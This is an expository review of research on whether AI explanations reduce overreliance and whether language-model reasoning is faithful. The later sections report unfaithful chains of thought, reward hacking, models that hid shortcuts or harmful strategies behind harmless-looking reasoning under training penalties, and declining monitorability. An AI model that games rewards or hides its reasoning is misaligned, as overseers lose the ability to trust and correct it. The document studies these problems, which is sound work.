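Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if an AI answers a question about a passage and writes a paragraph justifying its answer, reading that paragraph critically is about as much work as reading the passage. People then have little reason to bother with the explanation, so it can't reduce overreliance.

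To test this, the researchers asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on 10-by-10 or 25-by-25 mazes. On 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and got more mazes right. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, but in a large maze, checking whether the highlighted route crosses a wall takes much less work than searching for the exit.

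The researchers then gave 170 more people the route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the highlighting but was much more tedious to check. People who received it accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who had no explanation.

For another 15 people, the researchers made the mistakes as obvious as possible by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of these people accepted a wrong suggestion, though each saw only about three.

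In an experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. If one suggestion in five is wrong, checking a maze is worth at most 10 cents on average with the larger bonus ($0.2 \times 50$) and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one.

These experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. Anyone can tell that a route through a wall is wrong, even without knowing the right exit. The researchers also designed the explanations so that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, whereas a real model can give a wrong diagnosis with an explanation that has no obvious mistake.

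Some simple algebra shows how these two things, the effort of checking and the visibility of mistakes, work together. Suppose people check a share $c$ of the explanations, reject an output if its explanation looks faulty, and accept everything else. Let $w$ be the share of wrong outputs whose explanations look faulty, and $r$ the share of right outputs whose explanations do. Then $a = 1 - cr$ and $b = 1 - cw$, so discrimination is

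$$a - b = c\,(w - r).$$

People check explanations more often (a higher $c$) when checking is easier or the reward is bigger. In the mazes, explanations looked faulty for every wrong output ($w = 1$) and for no right ones ($r = 0$), so any increase in checking improved discrimination by the same amount. But if explanations look faulty for 40% of wrong outputs and 30% of right ones, even a person who checks every explanation has a discrimination of only 10 percentage points.

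The formula also shows how cognitive forcing could backfire. If forcing raises the share of explanations people check from 30% to 80%, and the other two figures stay at 40% and 30%, people accept fewer wrong outputs (68% instead of 88%) but also fewer right ones (76% instead of 91%). Discrimination rises from 3 points to 8. But if the model is right 80% of the time, appropriate reliance falls from about 75% to 67%, because people reject more right outputs.

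### Used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied a more common kind of explanation. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements, which included photographs and technical details, were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 also classified each price, and was right 75% of the time when compared with answers set by three car experts.

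Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw its verdict based on the photographs alone and its verdict based on the technical details alone. Half of each group also got a short written explanation with every verdict.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
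| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for people who saw all three. The overall gain was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned. With explanations, people accepted right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. But they were no better at catching the model's mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

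Explanations may still have improved people's judgement slightly. Averaged over the groups, discrimination was 9.9 points without explanations and 12.3 with them. That difference could be due to chance, but each person saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the experiment would probably have missed a small effect. Most of the gain in appropriate reliance, however, can be explained without any improvement in judgement. People with explanations accepted about 4 points more of the model's advice overall. If that rise had been the same for right and wrong advice, it would have added 2 points to appropriate reliance, out of an average gain of about 3.

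Every group would have done better by accepting all of the model's advice, which would have scored 75%. When people overrode the model, its advice was more than twice as likely to be right as wrong. This is a common result. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Showing people the model's separate verdicts had a worse effect than showing them explanations. When the photographs and the technical details led the model to the same verdict, showing people this agreement made them accept right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). Their discrimination fell from about 8 points to 5. Agreement did not make the model more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time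 whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Showing people that the verdicts disagreed changed almost nothing.

The participants never learned whether they had been right. In ordinary use, disagreement between a model's separate verdicts might be a sign of error, and people who learned the correct answers might come to use it. Even so, this result is grounds for caution about explanations that give several reasons for one conclusion. People seem to have treated the verdicts' agreement as independent confirmation, though the same model produced them all and could make the same mistake in each.

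### Evidence, sources and inconsistencies

The explanations in the car experiment described the model's reasons but added no new facts about the car. In fact-checking, people can look at the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (January 2026) gave 208 people eight claims that a language model had judged true or false based on two documents. Participants could click to open the documents, and for each claim they chose either to use the model's prediction or to do more research.

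All participants saw the model's certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the model's prediction, and another read an explanation of why its certainty was high or low. Half the predictions were wrong, so participants could not raise their scores just by accepting more of them.

| | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
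| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

All three groups told right outputs from wrong ones fairly well, and the differences between them could be chance. Warren and colleagues think this was because of the documents. Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Among people without explanations, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. So people with explanations partly used them in place of the documents, and did about as well.

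The documents plausibly helped, but the experiment can't show how much because it had no group without them. The certainty percentages may also have helped, since people used 63% of the predictions the model was more certain about and 47% of the others. The task was also easier in one respect than judging car prices, because people who chose to do more research only had to doubt the model's answer, not find a better one.

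People can still misjudge claims when they have documents to consult. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved passages, explanations from a language model, or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they had judged a claim wrongly. People who got only explanations were less confident than people who got the passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

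Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether naming sources helps people who ask a language model questions. Warren and colleagues report that participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the model listed its sources, although they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. One possible reason is that the sources looked credible, and the researchers had made sure that the linked pages were accurate. A respectable link next to a wrong answer might make people more likely to accept the answer.

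The same researchers also looked at explanations that contradict themselves. According to Mishra and colleagues, the contradictions made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer, a little like the wall in the maze. This helps only if the model contradicts itself when its answer is wrong and not when it is right.

### Longer explanations

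Some explanations seem to persuade people because they are long. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, writes that long, fluent explanations make a model seem like an authority, so people don't really check whether they have understood. He bases this on experiments with 301 people by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, but the experiments support only part of his account.

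Of the 301 people, 179 took part in the test of explanation length. Each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and the rest with only a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

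Longer explanations made people more confident in answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the AUC, which here is the chance that a person is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements of confidence alone, and the statistical test favoured there being no real difference between the two. The researchers did not examine why longer explanations raised confidence but not accuracy of judgement. Koch's point about authority is one possible explanation.

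Both figures are low partly because the researchers told the model to sound sure, fairly sure or unsure regardless of how sure it was, so the wording gave people no clue to which answers were right. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, people did a little better, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers distinguished right from wrong much better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

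Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed only the cases in which the model's wording happened to match its probability. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most of them didn't know the subjects well enough. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. This fits the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that confidence scores can improve calibration without improving decisions.

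These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Current models answer more questions correctly and write differently, so the effects may now be larger or smaller.

### Is calibration by explanation a false assumption?

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (February 2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue that the field should give up the idea that explanations can calibrate people's trust, which they list among five false assumptions. As their main evidence, they quote the finding from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment that people treat explanations "as a general signal of competence" instead of evaluating each one. They also describe a study of brain imaging in which fluent explanations from GPT-4 encouraged people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

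Another of their examples is weaker. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, advice from a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations failed to protect the clinicians from bad advice, but the study doesn't show that the explanations did any harm, because the bad advice would presumably have lowered accuracy without them.

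The claim is well supported as a description of what explanations usually do. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations helped no more than showing the prediction alone. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, explanations based on features or similar examples had no effect on appropriate reliance.

Explanations can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. People who saw a highlighted route through a large maze accepted fewer wrong suggestions and got more mazes right. Koch also describes a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge their own knowledge and decide what to delegate to the model. The explanations worked when they showed where the model's reasoning differed from the person's.

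Afroogh and colleagues could reasonably reply that they are writing about after-the-fact explanations of complex models, which the maze experiments didn't test. The simulated AI had no hidden workings to explain, and its route was closer to a proof than to an account of how it had reached its answer. But this reply changes the claim. The problem would then be explanations that describe the model without giving people a way to check its answer, and designers can often offer something else.

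The paper makes an exception for safeguards that require people to verify an output, such as a prompt to consider why the recommendation might be wrong. But cognitive forcing made people reject right predictions as well as wrong ones. People who stop to think about an explanation still need to find something in it that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

Explanations have worked best when they gave people something to check against the case, when checking took much less effort than doing the task, and when wrong answers came with visible faults. The highlighted route through a large maze met all three conditions. The written directions contained the same faults but took too much effort to check. In the car experiment, people could read the explanations quickly, but a sensible-sounding argument about mileage and equipment could accompany a wrong verdict as easily as a right one.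 Mishra and colleagues cite a similar argument from Fok and Weld (2024) that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify an answer.

Whether people notice a fault also depends on how much they know about the task. In the car experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice. Experts might therefore benefit more from explanations than most experiments suggest, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without expertise in the task.

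Researchers could test beforehand whether explanations might help people spot wrong outputs. They could show the intended users a set of explanations, half of them for wrong outputs, and ask which ones look faulty. If the users pick out the wrong outputs no better than chance, easier checking, bigger rewards and more time will not help them.

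## Whether explanations are true to the model

An explanation can look sensible and fit the case but still be false, because the model reached its output in some other way. Suppose a loan officer reads that a model refused an applicant because of high debts, and concludes that it assesses applicants much as she would. If the model based the refusal on the applicant's postcode, she is trusting it for reasoning it never used. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, her trust is unwarranted even if the model is accurate.

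Some explanations are useful without being faithful to the model. Someone who checks a mathematical proof line by line has good reason to accept the conclusion, regardless of how the model found it. The highlighted maze routes helped people in the same way. But someone who wants to know what a model will do in other cases, or whether it discriminates, needs a faithful explanation.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

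Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If an explanation agrees with a black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no grounds for trusting the explanation or, in turn, the model.

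An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether someone released from jail will be arrested again, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Because these are correlated with race in the data, a second model that did use race could reproduce many of the same predictions. Anyone who used the second model to explain the first would wrongly conclude that the first predicts an arrest because the person is black.

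Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in US bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. The same mistake can hide discrimination. If a model uses race, an explanation based on postcodes might reproduce most of its outputs and make the model look fair.

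Other explanations leave out too much to be informative. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier, but not what the classifier did with them. In an example from Rudin, the heatmaps of a husky photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A person who saw only the map for the correct label might well find it convincing.

### Approximations with known errors

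Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists often distort things on purpose to make them easier to understand. For example, physicists treat gas molecules as points that take up no space, which is false but works well at low pressure. Sullivan aims to separate such idealisations from explanations that deceive.

The physicists know roughly where their approximation fails, and users of an explanation can find this out too if they can run both the explanation and the model and compare the results. A bank could do this for every application and withhold the explanation from the one applicant in ten for whom the two disagree. In the LIME example, the bank can confirm the advice about reducing debt with a single query to the loan model and then safely pass it on, even though the explanation fails at much higher incomes.

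This answers Rudin's point about the 90%, but not her point about race, because checking the model's outputs doesn't show whether the explanation gives the right reasons for them. Testing the reasons requires changing the features one at a time and seeing whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Outsiders can't easily do this with COMPAS because its workings are a trade secret.

Rudin herself accepts that imperfect explanations can expose faults. She describes a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images to indicate the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. If an explanation leads researchers to suspect such a fault, they can test for it by covering up the word.

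### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin's alternative is to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so there is no second model that could be unfaithful to it. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest.

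On the Broward County data, these rules produced false alarms and missed arrests at about the same rates as COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter each one incorrectly 1% of the time, about 73% of people will have at least one mistake in their record ($1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$).

Anyone can read the rules and object to them. A defence lawyer would quickly notice that they predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no previous offences. Rudin has said that interpretable models may produce distrust as well as trust, because they let people decide for themselves. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, this is an advantage, since the distrust would be based on what the model actually does.

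Companies have little reason to offer such models, because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker regulation would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

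Rudin restated her case in an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026). She said that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support a complex model. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict that difference from the records, so a complex model has little additional real pattern to learn. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

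She also described the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit the same data equally well. If there are many good models, some are likely to be simple, and some may also meet other requirements, such as fairness. But the effect limits what an interpretable model can tell people. A feature that matters a lot in one good model may not matter at all in another, so reading a single model shows how that model works, not which features matter in the world.

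### Where black boxes still perform better

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data whose columns mean something to people, such as age, income or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when engineers read the simple models, noticed that something was wrong and corrected the data.

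She accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some kinds of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. In 2018 she wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She had worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, mostly with data that suits simple models.

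No interpretable model comes close to a leading language model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train language models whose internal connections are sparse enough for people to trace. These models lose performance, and they would have to be much larger than ordinary ones to make up for it, which is currently impractical. So a court or bank that scores people from a few dozen facts can probably follow Rudin's advice, but a hospital that wants a system to read doctors' notes and answer questions about them has to rely on testing and on explanations that may be unfaithful.

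### Explanations written to mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* was an early demonstration that researchers can design post-hoc explanations of a black box to mislead experts. Those explanations were made from lists of features, but language models can now write fluent arguments for a wrong answer on almost any subject.

In *When AI Persuades* (February 2026), Fan, Zhang and Yuan tested how far people trust such arguments. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions, with an AI's answer to each and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written misleading explanations for them in the same range of styles. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

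| Basis for the rating | Right answer, valid explanation | Wrong answer, misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

When people relied on the explanation, as they did for about 65% of the ratings, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. People who used their own knowledge were much better at telling the two apart. The misleading explanations were most convincing when they resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

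The near-tie in the first row partly results from how Fan and colleagues divided the ratings. Someone who spotted a wrong answer would often say they had used their own knowledge, which would move that rating to the second row. The researchers had also discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, so the rest were more persuasive than average.

This experiment tested whether people notice false arguments, not whether they notice explanations that are unfaithful to the model. A language model also wrote the valid explanations after being told which answer to defend, so even those may not describe how any model reached the answer. Readers would probably find faithfulness even harder to judge, because the text of an explanation may not show whether it is faithful.

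### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and some researchers use it as one. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

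*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with the foundational demonstration, in 2023, that the reasoning a model writes out can omit what decided its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models often chose that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead argued in detail for whichever answer they had picked.

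Later researchers made this into a standard test. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint such as "the answer is C", and keep the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. They count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the test on two models trained to reason at length, and Chua and Evans (2025) compared one of these models with an ordinary model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint.

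| Researchers | Model | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-V3 | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

Chua and Evans found that models trained to reason at length can do much better than a comparison model, and Young found that the training method and the model's family mattered more than its size. But the figures depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 59% in another. When Young used three methods to judge whether the same responses mentioned the hint, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

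How often a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's written reasoning could therefore reliably alert people to some dangers and still be a poor guide to why the model usually answers as it does.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A language model does many calculations at once, and a few sentences can't report them all. Reasoning that omits a hint may still correctly describe other things that affected the answer.

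Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements, which help show what the hint test measures. Suppose a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm and answers 30 cm.

- Causal relevance: each step should make a difference. If the model still answers 30 cm after someone changes the step about the third side, that step wasn't doing any work.
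- Causal dependence: the answer should come from the reasoning. If the prompt contains the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies it while presenting the sum as its own, the answer came from somewhere else.
- Completeness: the reasoning should include everything that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness: the steps should be correct by the standards of the subject.

They call all four necessary but also say soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. The second statement is more convincing, because a model that makes an arithmetic mistake and reports it accurately has given a faithful explanation of a wrong answer.

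Reasoning that fails to mention a hint is incomplete, but it may still meet the other requirements. To check, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. If the model's answer changed, the reasoning had influenced it. In many settings more than 20% of the failed cases passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. In a second test, they made the model unlearn individual steps and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the cases they could test passed, whatever the task or hint. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, but Zaman and Srivastava report that the findings also hold for larger models and for models trained to reason.

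They also asked the models for many responses to the same question. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, one model had a chance of about 90% of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the omissions were mostly a matter of compression. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would do about as well, since

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

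A user normally reads one response, not 16. Extra tries made little difference when the hints were hidden data tags or black squares beside the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, and they don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful. How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student may learn something from reasoning that omits the professor's opinion, but the omission would mislead someone checking whether the model gives in to authority.

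Tests that alter the reasoning can also be hard to interpret. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. The step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have had several ways to reach the same answer. If a deletion does change the answer, that may be because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write, not because the missing step mattered.

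Looking inside a model can sometimes reveal what its explanation leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 digit by digit and carrying the one, but researchers who traced its computation found that it had also used a kind of lookup table for sums of about that size.

### Rewarding explanations that people like

Developers often train language models by rewarding responses that people rate highly. The raters can see whether an explanation is clear and convincing, but not whether it is faithful. Suppose a model chooses B because the previous answers were all B. Raters will mark it down if it gives this as its reason, but they will probably like a well-argued paragraph about the subject. The model can therefore earn a higher rating by changing its explanation while still choosing answers the same way.

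*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar problem in a Google training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

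According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training. If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming slightly less common, although they had increased by about a quarter.

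This was a small run and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a similar finding by Baker and colleagues, who included a check on the written reasoning in the reward. Their models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies.

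Neither experiment rewarded explanations for pleasing people, so applying the results to that kind of training is an inference. It seems reasonable because in both cases a model can improve its score by changing only the text. Rewarding explanations for pleasing people could also remove some of the evidence needed for warranted distrust, since a bad reason stated openly in an explanation is one of the easiest faults to spot.

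Developers could leave the reasoning alone and train only the final answer to please people, but many people read only the answer. Using a keyword search, Young found that the models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% in their answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it mentions a hint.

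Even reasoning that developers leave alone may become less informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Better base models and some architectural changes improved the first ability, and some kinds of training can increase the second. The paper calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra was already doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

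Developers could instead reward faithfulness directly. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt to do this by penalising inconsistencies during training. It worked only partly, and on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that did not describe what had caused their answers. Zaman and Srivastava warn that models trained to pass the hint test may learn to mention hints rather than to give a faithful account of what affected their answers.
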